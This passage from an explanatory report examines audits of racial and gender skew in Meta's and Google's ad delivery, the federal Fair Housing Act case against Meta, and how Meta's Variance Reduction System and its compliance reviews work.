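The researchers also tested three private universities, DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. They chose the three from a 2018 list by Veterans Education Success, an advocacy group, and paired them with the same public universities as before, using the colleges' own pictures in the ads. The audience for the DeVry ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's. In all three pairs, the private university's ad had the larger share of Black people in its audience, and the difference was statistically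 significant in two.

The colleges are active advertisers with a documented record of legal trouble, which brings the experiment closer to a real harm. The experiment doesn't show that the legal trouble affected delivery, because the researchers didn't compare these universities with similar ones that had no such record. The tests show that the two ads reached different mixes of people, but not how many Black users missed an ad for a public university.

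### Why the college study turns to disparate impact

Imana and colleagues base their legal argument on disparate impact, which does not depend on Meta's intent. The paired design would help a plaintiff show that Meta's delivery system caused the disparity, and Meta would then have to justify it.

It could point to differences the experiment did not remove. Black users may know Strayer better, or have relatives who went there, and so be more likely to click. The researchers acknowledge that such ties could matter, and reduced the influence of these ties by avoiding elite colleges and targeting random voters in a state where none of the colleges is based.

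The choice of statute is a bigger problem. The federal law the paper cites bans racial discrimination by schools that receive federal money, and a platform that carries their ads is not a school. The paper's other example, the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act, covers education and protects more traits, including sex, age and religion. A later lawsuit against Meta over college ads raised part of this argument in court.

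### When inferred race hides a skew

The racial audits depend on voter files that record race, which only a few states publish. Elsewhere, auditors have to guess each person's race, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates it from surname and place of residence. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) analyzes how wrong guesses affect a paired test.

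They applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew, and assigned a voter to a race when BISG gave it a probability above 50%. Of the people labeled Black, only half were Black and 47% were white. Of those labeled white, 14% were Black. An auditor who used these labels to target 15,000 Black and 15,000 white people would actually target about 9,600 Black people and 19,500 white people, plus some people of other races.

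Like the voters who had moved in the 2019 study, the wrong labels can shrink a measured skew but can't create one. Let *p* be the share of people labeled Black who are not Black, and *q* the share of people labeled white who are Black. For small gaps, the researchers' model implies:

$$\text{measured gap} \approx \text{true gap} \times (1 - p - q)$$

With the North Carolina error rates, the auditor sees only about 35% of the true gap. Suppose she targets 30,000 people, and an ad is 10% less likely than a neutral ad to reach any given Black person and 10% more likely to reach any given white person. If each ad reaches about 2,000 people, the model gives these results:

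| How the auditor determines race | Gap between the ads | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Known race | 5.0 points | 3.1 |
| BISG, uncorrected | 1.7 points | 1.1 |
| BISG, corrected | 4.3 points | 2.9 |

The threshold is 1.64, so the uncorrected test misses a skew that the auditor would easily have found if she had known everyone's race.

To correct for mislabeling, the auditor first measures the error rates on similar people whose race she knows. She then gets from the platform's report the number of people labeled Black and the number labeled white who saw the ad. From these two numbers she can calculate the general rate of delivery and the size of the skew. She can then estimate how many viewers in each group have the wrong label, move them to the right group and repeat the significance test. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the corrected test found true gaps of roughly 4 to 13 points that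 the uncorrected test missed. Larger audiences also help, as does a stricter cutoff for accepting BISG's guess, though the stricter cutoff excludes people whose names are weak evidence of their race.

The correction may make the auditor too confident. It magnifies chance differences between two ads along with real ones, and the final test does not account for this. The researchers modeled only the average error and left its variation for later work. They also assumed that the platform responds to a person's true race. A white person whom BISG labels Black may live in a mostly Black neighborhood, and if the platform's software responds to neighborhood, the labels would hide less of the skew than the formula estimates. Nobody has yet reported using the correction on real ads.

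### Audits of other platforms and ads

Few researchers have used a full paired design outside Facebook and LinkedIn. For a Princeton senior thesis, *Auditing Google Ad Delivery Optimization for Gender-Based Discrimination in Job Advertisements*, Wu (2025) ran 61 experiments on Google's Display Network, the websites and apps where Google places ads. Job ads shown across the whole network, the default setting, reached an audience that was 63% men, compared with 50% for ads limited to YouTube's website. Varying the gender implied by the picture had no consistent effect. The choice of sites may therefore matter more on Google than how its system processes an ad's content, and an employer who keeps the default may never learn that it affects the audience.

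*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) examined a state agency's Google Search campaign advertising help for small businesses. The agency wanted half the audience to be women, but in some contexts Google showed the ads to more men. Because the campaign had no paired ad for comparison, the study can't separate the effect of Google's predictions from the effects of who searched for the agency's keywords and what rivals bid. Corpus and Koenecke argue that careful audits cost too much for most advertisers, who have to rely on the gender labels Google supplies. Google has no label for some users, and the leading audit designs exclude these users.

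Research on political ads involves the same trade-off between scale and proof. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) used records from Meta's public ad library and controlled for the ads' content and targeting. The library doesn't show what advertisers paid for different users or how people responded, so the study could not establish why men and women saw different ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), like earlier audits, used paired ads, but to test the system Meta built under its settlement with the US government.

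## The federal housing case against Meta and the system it required

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) adjusts bids in the ad auction so that the people who see a housing ad more closely resemble the people who could have seen it. Meta built the system to settle a federal case that HUD opened in August 2018, when most public criticism of Facebook's ads was still about the options the company gave advertisers.

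### From targeting to delivery

HUD can file a housing complaint itself if the problem is national in scope or if it knows of no victim willing to come forward. It filed one against Facebook on August 13, 2018. All the examples HUD (2018) gave when it announced the complaint concerned targeting. A landlord could show an ad only to men, hide it from people interested in "deaf culture" or "parenting", or draw a red line around ZIP codes whose residents would not see it.

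On March 28, 2019, HUD charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act. The charge meant that HUD had investigated and found reasonable cause to believe the law was broken, but it was not a ruling. HUD objected to Facebook's own choices as well as the advertisers'. Its *Charge of Discrimination* alleged that Facebook considered sex, and close proxies for the other protected traits, when it decided who would see an ad and how much the advertiser would pay to reach each person. The proxies could include the pages people visited, the apps they had and the places they went during the day.

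HUD also argued that advertisers could not solve the problem by targeting widely, because Facebook would still not show the ad to people it expected to ignore the ad. The agency quoted an old help page where Facebook explained that if men were cheaper and easier to reach than women, it would "automatically spend more" of the budget on men. When HUD (2019) announced the charge, its general counsel, Paul Compton, said that an "opaque and complex" process did not exempt Facebook from the law.

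### Which research came first

Ali and colleagues published their delivery experiment on April 3, 2019, six days after the charge, so HUD can't have relied on the published paper. The charge's footnotes cite only Facebook's own web pages. HUD could have read two 2018 papers, Speicher and colleagues' on proxies and Lambrecht and Tucker's on the higher price of reaching women, but the charge mentions neither. Researchers may also have talked to HUD privately, though nothing in the charge indicates this.

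Facebook itself may have been the more important source. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022), Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that its delivery algorithms used race and sex as variables. HUD was investigating the company for part of that year, but the Justice Department did not say to whom Facebook acknowledged this.

When the Justice Department sued in June 2022, it could draw on several outside studies. Its complaint cites the results for Special Ad Audiences that Sapiezynski and colleagues published in December 2019, though it does not name them. It also cites unnamed researchers who found that housing ads picturing a Black family were less likely to reach white users than identical ads picturing a white family. Outside research clearly influenced the claim about lookalike tools and supported the claim about delivery, but HUD had made both claims before the April 2019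 experiment or the December 2019 paper appeared.

### The three claims in the lawsuit

In April 2019 Facebook chose to have a federal court hear HUD's charge instead of one of the agency's own judges. That choice normally gives the Justice Department 30 days to sue, but the two sides agreed to suspend the deadline. The department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), filed jointly with Meta, says they negotiated for over three years. The department filed both the lawsuit and the settlement on June 21, 2022, and called the case its first to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

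The claim about trait-based targeting covered the menus that had let advertisers include or exclude people by sex, family status, "multicultural affinity" and similar categories. Facebook had removed many of these options for housing ads in 2019, but the department called the changes insufficient and easy to reverse. In April 2021, advertisers could still target credit ads with options that Facebook had said it prohibited. The department argued that Facebook shared responsibility with the advertisers because it had created the categories and been "deliberately indifferent" to how people used them.

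The department argued that Facebook, not the advertiser, decided who resembled the people on a list, both in its lookalike tools and in Special Ad Audiences. It also alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected traits from the inputs would not be enough.

The claim about ad delivery went furthest because it did not require any wrongdoing by the advertiser. The department argued disparate treatment, alleging that Facebook had deliberately given its prediction software data that contained or reflected protected traits and had let the software use them whenever they helped predict clicks. It also argued disparate impact, alleging that the software steered some housing ads away from Black users, regardless of anyone's intent.

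This claim also concerned old data. Suppose that in 2017 landlords excluded a woman from their ads because Facebook had labeled her a mother. In 2020, Facebook's records would show no clicks from her on those ads, making her look less interested in housing than a man who had received and clicked on them. The 2019 settlement removed the label from the menu but left those records in place. The mechanism is plausible, but the department did not estimate how much it affected later ads.

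The Justice Department relied partly on HUD's regulation about the choice of media and locations for housing ads, and applied it to a platform that chooses which individuals see an ad. Meta denied all the allegations and disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to the conduct. No court decided who was right, because the case settled, and a judge reviewing a settlement checks that it is fair and reasonable but does not rule on the underlying claims.

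### The government's own tests

The department also described its own audit. It bought over 150 ads for real houses, picked at random, in two neighboring towns in New York State, one more than 60% African-American and the other more than 90% white. The ads targeted people who lived near the towns but not in either one. This audience had equal numbers of Black and white people, matched for income, sex and age. Facebook showed the ads more than 80,000 times.

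Ads for houses in the mostly white town went disproportionately to white users, and those for houses in the mostly Black town to Black users. Further tests indicated that users' expressed interest in living in one of the towns did not explain the difference. Tests in other parts of the country that controlled for sex, age and income also found racial disparities.

This design ruled out differences in users' income as an explanation for the result, which the 2019 housing ads had not done. However, house prices differed between the two towns, so the software may have responded to price as well as location. The department called the steering "substantial and highly statistically significant" but gave no percentages and did not explain how it measured the race of the people reached. Without those details, outsiders can't compare the size of the skew with the results of other audits.

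### What Meta agreed to

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) contains these main terms, all of them limited to housing ads:

| Subject | Meta's obligation |
|---|---|
| Penalty | Pay $115,054, the maximum under the Act |
| Lookalike tools | Stop offering Special Ad Audiences and lookalike audiences by December 31, 2022 |
| Targeting options | Keep the 2019 limits, and give the department 30 days to object to any new option |
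| Ad delivery | Build a system to reduce variance by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity |
| Identifying housing ads | Report every four months on ads that its checks had missed or wrongly flagged |
| Public library | Keep active housing ads searchable, and tell users about it |

The $115,054 penalty was trivial for Meta, equal to about 32 seconds of its 2021 advertising revenue of about $114.9 billion. The complaint had also asked for damages for users, but the settlement provided none. The settlement's value therefore depended on the changes to Meta's system.

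The targeting rules mostly repeated those that Facebook had accepted in 2019. But that earlier private agreement ran for only three years, and the federal settlement kept the rules enforceable for longer. The duty to change ad delivery was new. It covered only sex and race, although the lawsuit had alleged discrimination on seven traits, including religion, disability and family status. A system that balanced an ad's audience by sex and race could still steer the ad away from parents with young children.

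When the Justice Department and Meta signed the settlement, they had not agreed how well the new system had to work. They gave themselves until December 16, 2022, to set targets. If they failed, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year, and the department had warned that it would then take the case to court. They needed a few more weeks, and on January 9, 2023, the Justice Department (2023) told the court that they had agreed on targets. The agreement extended the settlement and the court's oversight to June 27, 2026. Meta launched the VRS for US housing ads the same day the department informed the court.

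An independent reviewer had to verify Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, and the department agreed. The settlement required the reviewer to have expertise in algorithmic fairness and excluded any firm that either side had consulted about the case. Meta paid the reviewer's fees. This is common in audits, but it gives the reviewer a financial tie to the company it checks. A court could settle disputes over what information Guidehouse needed.

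The reviewer only had to verify that Meta met the agreed targets, not judge whether they were a good measure of discrimination. If Meta missed the targets once, it had to explain why and describe how it would do better. The parties could start a formal dispute over the targets only after two misses in a row, and the department then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court.

### How the settlement measures variance

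The calculation starts with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits an ad's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. People who saw more ads count for more. If *T* is the eligible audience and *n* is the number of ads that user *u* saw, the *eligible ratio* of a group *g* is:

$$\text{eligible ratio}_g = \frac{\sum_{u \in T \cap g} n_u}{\sum_{u \in T} n_u}$$

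Suppose an ad's eligible audience is 1,000 women who each saw 600 ads and 1,000 men who each saw 400. The eligible ratio for women is 60%, although they are half of the people. Weighting people by the number of ads they saw makes some sense, because Meta has fewer chances to show an ad to someone who seldom opens the app. But if a group uses the platforms less, its lower share becomes part of the baseline, and the system does nothing to raise it.

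The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the impressions that the ad actually received. Variance combines the differences between the two ratios:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\text{delivery ratio}_g - \text{eligible ratio}_g\right|$$

If women and men each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and an ad receives 400 impressions among women and 600 among men, each group's share of impressions differs from its eligible ratio by 10 points. Half the sum of these differences is 10%, so 100 of the 1,000 impressions would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience. Halving the sum avoids counting each misplaced impression twice, once for the group that gained it and once for the group that lost it. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), in which Meta's engineers describe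 the VRS, calls this measure the "shuffle distance". The settlement uses the name Earth Mover's Distance.

For race and ethnicity there are four groups. Here are two invented ads with the same eligible audience:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio, ad A | Delivery ratio, ad B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| Black | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% |
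| **Variance** | | **6%** | **10%** |

For ad A, the differences are 6, 2, 4 and 0 points, which add up to 12, and the variance is half that, or 6%. Ad B reaches no Black users, yet its variance is only 10%, which meets the looser of the settlement's two thresholds. The formula counts differences as shares of the whole audience, so an ad can exclude a small group entirely without raising the variance much.

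### The coverage targets

Meta did not have to bring every ad under a threshold. The targets concern *coverage*:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of housing ads with variance at or below the threshold}}{\text{number of housing ads counted}}$$

The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed at the December level until the end of the settlement.

| Ads counted | Trait | Variance threshold | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023 |
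|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race or ethnicity | 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race or ethnicity | 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
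| More than 1,000 impressions | Race or ethnicity | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race or ethnicity | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The targets for race are lower at every stage. Even at the final level, about one ad in five could have a racial variance above 10%, and the targets don't limit how far above, so an ad at 40% counts the same as an ad at 12%. The sex and race targets are separate, so if different ads failed on each trait, Meta could comply when only 70.3% of the ads with at least 300 impressions met the 10% threshold on both.

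The Justice Department concluded before the launch that the system would "substantially reduce" variance. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) later criticized the variance measure for counting impressions instead of people and giving small and large ads equal weight.

### Estimating race and protecting privacy

To calculate variance by sex, Meta uses what people state in their profiles. It doesn't ask US users their race, so it estimates race with BISG. The method combines two sets of census figures, one on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and one on where people of each race live. For surname *s*, ZIP code *z* and race *r*, the standard formula is:

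$$P(r \mid s,z) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(z \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(z \mid r')}$$

In a made-up example, half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. A user with that surname lives in a ZIP code that is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the user is Black is 0.5 × 4 divided by (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. If the two ZIP code figures were reversed, the probability would be 20%.

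Meta used a 50% threshold to assign people to groups, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the reviewer, Guidehouse. Meta made no estimate for users whose ZIP code was unknown or had fewer than 100 adults, and left their impressions out of the racial figures.

Imana and colleagues found in North Carolina that BISG mislabels many people at this threshold. Such errors probably make Meta's racial variance look smaller than it is. If they are equally common among the people eligible for an ad and the people who see it, they make the racial makeup of the two groups look more alike than it is.

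Meta also adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work out one person's sex or estimated race from a change in them, a technique called differential privacy. It adds fresh noise to each batch of impressions. Suppose a batch has 100 impressions and the noise typically shifts a group's count by 10. After one batch, the typical error is 10%. After 100 batches, many of the errors have canceled out, and the count is typically off by 100 out of 10,000 impressions, or 1%. The measurement is therefore least reliable when an ad has had few impressions. Meta gave Guidehouse evidence that the noise raised measured variance on average, so the noise is unlikely to have helped the company meet its targets.

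### How the VRS recognizes people without their race or sex

In each auction, the VRS has to estimate whether showing an ad to a user would reduce the ad's variance. But Meta designed it to work without individual users' sex or estimated race. It receives only group totals for each ad, so it has to predict from a user's behaviour which total the user is likely to add to.

For this it uses a *user embedding*, a list of numbers that summarizes what someone does on the platform. Timmaraju and colleagues trained a neural network to predict clicks on ads. One part of the network processed information about the user and another processed information about the ad. They used the output of the user part as the embedding. They excluded inputs that directly stated protected traits or were derived from them, and updated the embeddings daily.

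Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that the embedding still reflects those traits to some extent. The same correlation between behaviour and race or sex kept Special Ad Audiences skewed, but the VRS depends on it to identify which users an ad is not reaching.

The guesses come from two pieces of software called controllers, one for sex and one for race. Each receives the user's embedding and the direction of the ad's current variance (for example, that women have received too few impressions so far), but not the size of the shortfall. Its output is a vote either to raise the ad's bid or to leave it unchanged.

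Meta trained the controllers in a simulation that replayed past auctions with bids raised at random. After each batch of impressions, a controller received a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{impressions to under-served groups} - \text{impressions to over-served groups}$$

If 7 of 10 impressions went to women when women were under-served, the score was 4. The controller received no data on which of the ten users were women. But over many batches with different users, it could infer which kinds of embedding tended to raise the score, much as someone could estimate the price of bread from many receipts that list the items but show only the totals.

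### When the two controllers disagree

The controllers have equal votes, and a tie leaves the bid alone. Suppose an ad has so far reached too few women and too few Black users. If both controllers guess correctly, they vote as follows:

| User | Sex controller | Race controller | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | Raise | Raise | Bid goes up |
| White woman | Raise | Leave | Tie, no increase |
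| Black man | Leave | Raise | Tie, no increase |
| White man | Leave | Leave | No increase |

As a result, only Black women become more likely to see the ad, which moves both totals in the right direction. Once one group has caught up, the votes change. Meta's engineers tried other voting rules and found that this one worked best.

They also built a version that lowers the bid whenever the vote does not raise it. As they describe the design, a tie would lower the bid, making the ad less likely to reach the Black man in the table even though his group is under-served.

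The white paper gives the VRS a third aim, balancing audiences by age, which neither the settlement nor the Fair Housing Act requires. Timmaraju and colleagues report results only for gender and estimated race.

### One auction before and after adjustment

The VRS acts on the auction by multiplying the part of an ad's total that comes from the advertiser:

**total value = multiplier × (advertiser bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality**

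A multiplier of 1 changes nothing. Suppose an apartment ad has reached too few people like Maria and too many like Daniel, and the VRS can use multipliers of 2 and 0.5. In each auction, the only competing ad is from a shoe shop, and the VRS does not adjust it. The numbers are again invented.

| User | Ad | Bid × chance | Ad quality | Total before | Multiplier | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
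| Maria | Apartment | 2.0¢ | 0.5¢ | 2.5¢ | 2 | **4.5¢** |
| Maria | Shoe shop | 3.6¢ | 0.5¢ | **4.1¢** | None | 4.1¢ |
| Daniel | Apartment | 3.0¢ | 0.5¢ | **3.5¢** | 0.5 | 2.0¢ |
| Daniel | Shoe shop | 2.0¢ | 0.5¢ | 2.5¢ | None | **2.5¢** |

The adjustment moves the apartment ad from Daniel to Maria and the shoe ad from Maria to Daniel. If a furniture shop had also competed for Maria with a total of 6¢, the apartment ad would have lost despite its higher multiplier.

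This happens often because the VRS uses fixed multipliers instead of calculating what each auction would require. Meta's engineers studied past auctions and chose an upward multiplier large enough to put a housing ad in first place about 40% of the time. They chose a downward multiplier that would put the ad in last place about 85% of the time, so the system is better at keeping an ad from a user than at making sure the user sees it.

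The VRS treats any gap between an ad's actual audience and its eligible audience the same way, whether the gap comes from rival bids, predicted clicks or chance. A higher multiplier can therefore offset both the higher price of reaching women and a low click prediction. Meta wrote that changing the multiplier did not necessarily change what the advertiser paid, because the price also depends on the competing ads.

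### Meta's two-week test

Before describing the VRS publicly, Meta compared it with ordinary delivery in a simulation and then in a two-week test on its platforms. Timmaraju and colleagues calculated how much the VRS reduced the share of ads with variance above 10%, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions.

| Test | Bid adjustment | Reduction for gender | Reduction for race |
|---|---|---|---|
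| Simulation | Up only | 84% | 51% |
| Simulation | Up and down | 92% | 68% |
| Live platforms | Up only | 54% | 30% |
| Live platforms | Up and down | 76% | 54% |

The engineers attributed the weaker live results to technical overhead in the real system and to auctions that the simulation did not reproduce exactly. The live comparison is the better evidence because Meta ran it with real users and a control group that faced the same market.

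The percentages are relative reductions in the share of ads that exceeded the threshold. With a 54% reduction, a share of 40% without the VRS would fall to about 18%, and a share of 20% would fall to about 9%. The paper doesn't report the starting share, so the absolute improvement is unknown.

Raising bids alone produced most of the reduction for gender, but for race, adding the downward adjustment nearly doubled the effect. Lowering bids can bring an ad's racial shares into line simply by showing the ad to fewer people in the over-served group. The test measured only those shares, so it can't show whether more Black or Hispanic users saw housing ads. It also relied on Meta's estimates of race and used the same measure that Meta had trained the VRS to improve.

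Meta had promised from the start to use the system for job and credit ads too, as Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* reported. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced in October 2023 that Meta had done so in the United States. The extension was voluntary, and the coverage targets and Guidehouse's reviews still applied only to housing ads.

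## Tests of whether Meta's system worked

Guidehouse found that Meta had met its targets in every report the Justice Department had posted by January 2025. In June 2025 outside researchers published an experiment in which the VRS also brought the racial make-up of ads' audiences closer to the baseline. But ads in the experiment reached fewer people for the same money with the VRS than without it, and Meta's targets did not cover reach or cost.

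### What Guidehouse received and recalculated

Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row for each housing ad that had at least 300 impressions. According to Guidehouse, each row contained a coded ID for the ad, its start and end dates, and two sets of counts. "Potential impressions" counted all the ads that people in the eligible audience had recently seen, and "actual impressions" counted how many times the ad itself was shown. Meta broke both down by sex and estimated race and added its own figure for the variance.

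Guidehouse used these counts to recalculate the variance of every ad and then the coverage. For the three periods from September 2023 to August 2024, its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This rules out an arithmetic error but not much else, because both calculations start from the same counts. If Meta had miscounted impressions among Black users, Guidehouse would have reproduced the mistake.

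To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse made up 10,000 housing ads and 10 million users, each with a surname, sex and area of residence. Meta ran this data through its software, and Guidehouse carried out the same steps itself. The totals for each estimated racial group differed by 0.02% at most. Meta's software therefore applies BISG in the standard way, though the test didn't measure how often BISG puts real users in the right group.

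Guidehouse saw no records of individual users or impressions from real campaigns. It also couldn't go back to an ad's full eligible audience, because Meta keeps that list only briefly before taking a sample. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, which reports the outside experiment, adds that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information on costs. Guidehouse's job was to compare coverage with the targets, so it had no reason to estimate how ads would have been delivered without the VRS.

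### Results against the targets

These are the results for the three periods reported after the targets reached their final level:

| Ads counted | Trait | Variance threshold | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
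| At least 300 impressions | Race or ethnicity | 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Race or ethnicity | 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
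| More than 1,000 impressions | Race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta's narrowest margin was 1.2 percentage points, for race at the 10% threshold in late 2023. By the October 2024 report, that margin had grown to 3.7 points, but about one housing ad in six still had a racial variance above 10%.

The rules left some ads out of these figures. In 2023 an ad counted only if it started and ended within the same four-month period, so an ad that ran from June to October appeared in neither report. From 2024 an ad counted in the period when it ended, regardless of when it started. In early 2024 Meta also left out some ads that advertisers had labeled as both housing and another category, such as employment. Guidehouse added them back and found that Meta still exceeded the targets.

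The settlement called for reviews until June 2026, so several more should have followed. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, the last of them revised in December 2024. It is unclear whether the department published any later ones.

### Sampling, noise and estimated race

Meta doesn't measure an ad's whole eligible audience. It aims to sample 6,000 people from it, which puts the margin of error for a group that makes up half the audience at about 1.3 percentage points. (Meta weights people by how many ads they saw, so the true margin is somewhat larger.)

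Guidehouse reported that a software fault left about 10% of the samples from late November and December 2023 with less than three-quarters of the people Meta had requested. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. Guidehouse considered 385 people enough because a sample of that size has a margin of error of 5 points, a common standard in surveys. That standard is too loose here because a 5-point error in the baseline is as large as the stricter variance threshold, so it could make a balanced ad fail or a skewed one pass.

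Few samples were that small, and in the October 2024 report Guidehouse tested the worst case by counting ads with seriously deficient samples as failures on both thresholds. It did the same for ads whose impression totals by sex and by race differed by more than 20%, which can happen when Meta doesn't know a user's sex or ZIP code. Coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the required 80.1%.

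The random noise that Meta adds for privacy can greatly change the measured variance of a single ad. Meta processed the invented data 30 times, and one ad's racial variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1% although its impressions never changed. The same ad would have met the 5% threshold in one run and missed the 10% threshold in another. Over thousands of ads, most of these errors canceled out, and coverage at the 10% threshold was 78.6% with noise and 78.1% without it.

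Even that small increase is surprising, because Meta had shown that noise tends to raise variance, which should lower coverage. Guidehouse found an exception among ads with few impressions. Noise can push a small count below zero, and Meta then resets it to zero, which can reduce the measured variance. The effect was about half a point in the invented data, less than Meta's narrowest margin, so noise probably didn't affect whether Meta complied.

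Guidehouse also tried a stricter rule for estimating race, accepting BISG's result only when its probability was at least 60% instead of 50%. Without noise, coverage fell from 53.5% to 52.2% at the 5% threshold and rose from 78.1% to 80.5% at the 10% threshold. Guidehouse judged Meta's 50% cutoff reasonable because it is common practice. It seems Meta didn't choose the cutoff that made it look best overall, but such a technical choice may change coverage by as much as the margins in the early reports.

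### An experiment with and without the VRS

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, who had run the earlier audits of job and college ads, worked with Zeyu Shen on the 2025 experiment. They planned to run each ad twice, once with the VRS and once without it. Advertisers can't turn the VRS on or off directly, but Meta applies it to any ad declared as housing, so the researchers declared one copy as housing and left the other undeclared.

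The researchers advertised a hair product, golf, two public universities, insurance and a financial product instead of real housing, because Meta may reject a housing ad that the advertiser hasn't declared as one. They expected the hair ad to skew toward Black women and the golf ad toward white men.

Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours. It targeted 30,000 North Carolina voters, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. As in earlier audits, the researchers inferred race from location. They tested each of the six ads for race and for gender on three different sets of voters, which made 36 pairs. Every ad received at least 1,100 impressions.

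Meta doesn't publish the eligible ratio for an ad, so the researchers estimated it from the average audience of their own VRS ads. That audience was 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. Against this baseline, racial variance was above 10% without the VRS in all 18 pairs. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

The results for gender are less informative. Variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so the system had little to correct.

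### Fewer people for the same money

On average, an ad with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12.0% more per person reached. These are nearly the same finding because both copies of each ad had the same budget. If $20 reaches 1,000 people without the VRS and 902 with it, the cost per person rises from 2.00 to 2.22 cents, or about 11%. The reported 12.0% is an average over all the pairs, so it may not match this example exactly.

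The VRS would explain the increase because it raises an ad's bid for people a rival would otherwise have won and lowers it for people the ad could have reached for less. The advertiser in this experiment usually paid more per person, although Meta had said that changing the multiplier did not necessarily change the price. Meta's statement can be true of a single auction.

Advertisers can't see this because Meta doesn't report how the VRS affects a campaign. In Meta's public account of the system, last updated in December 2023, Austin, the company's vice president of civil rights, cites Guidehouse's findings as evidence of progress. The account does not cover reach or cost.

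### Ads declared as jobs or credit

The researchers reran the hair ad, declaring it as an employment or credit ad, to test whether the VRS worked as well in those categories, where Meta uses it voluntarily.

| How the researchers declared the hair ad | Black share of impressions | Variance from the 42% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
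| Not declared | 60–65% | 18–23% |

The job and credit versions were closer to the undeclared ad than to the housing version. Meta might have set looser targets for these categories, or none that applied to this ad. It hasn't published targets for either category, and the settlement didn't require them.

A test of one ad on three audiences can't establish how the VRS treats job ads in general, but the result is a poor sign for the category in which outside audits had found some of the clearest skews. The researchers asked Meta to publish its variance and coverage targets for jobs and credit, which would let others check how much the extension does.

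### How far to trust the experiment

The baseline is the weakest part of the variance results because the researchers took it from the VRS ads themselves, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to it. The benefit of the VRS would look much smaller if the true eligible ratio were 50% Black, because a VRS ad at 42% would then have a variance of 8% and an undeclared ad at 60% would have a variance of 10%.

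Some independent evidence supports the estimate. Meta couldn't match every voter on the uploaded lists to an account, and it matched more white voters than Black ones. The resulting audiences were about 43% Black and 45% male, almost the same as the estimated baseline. The check is good but incomplete, because eligible ratios also depend on how many ads each person has recently seen, which the researchers couldn't observe.

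The results for reach and cost don't depend on the baseline, but they are valid only if the declaration affects delivery solely through the VRS. If the housing label changes how Meta's software delivers a golf ad in some other way, that change would appear in the results as an effect of the VRS. Real housing ads might also need less correction than a hair ad chosen for its likely skew, and so might lose less reach.

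The researchers targeted the two copies of each ad at different sets of voters so that the copies would not bid against each other. Rival advertisers may have wanted one set more than the other. Because the researchers drew the sets at random and repeated each test three times, this should mostly add random error, though it makes the result from any single pair unreliable. To save money, they also didn't repeat the tests with the regions reversed, as is usual. A regional difference in taste would affect both copies, but it could still distort the estimate of how many viewers were Black.

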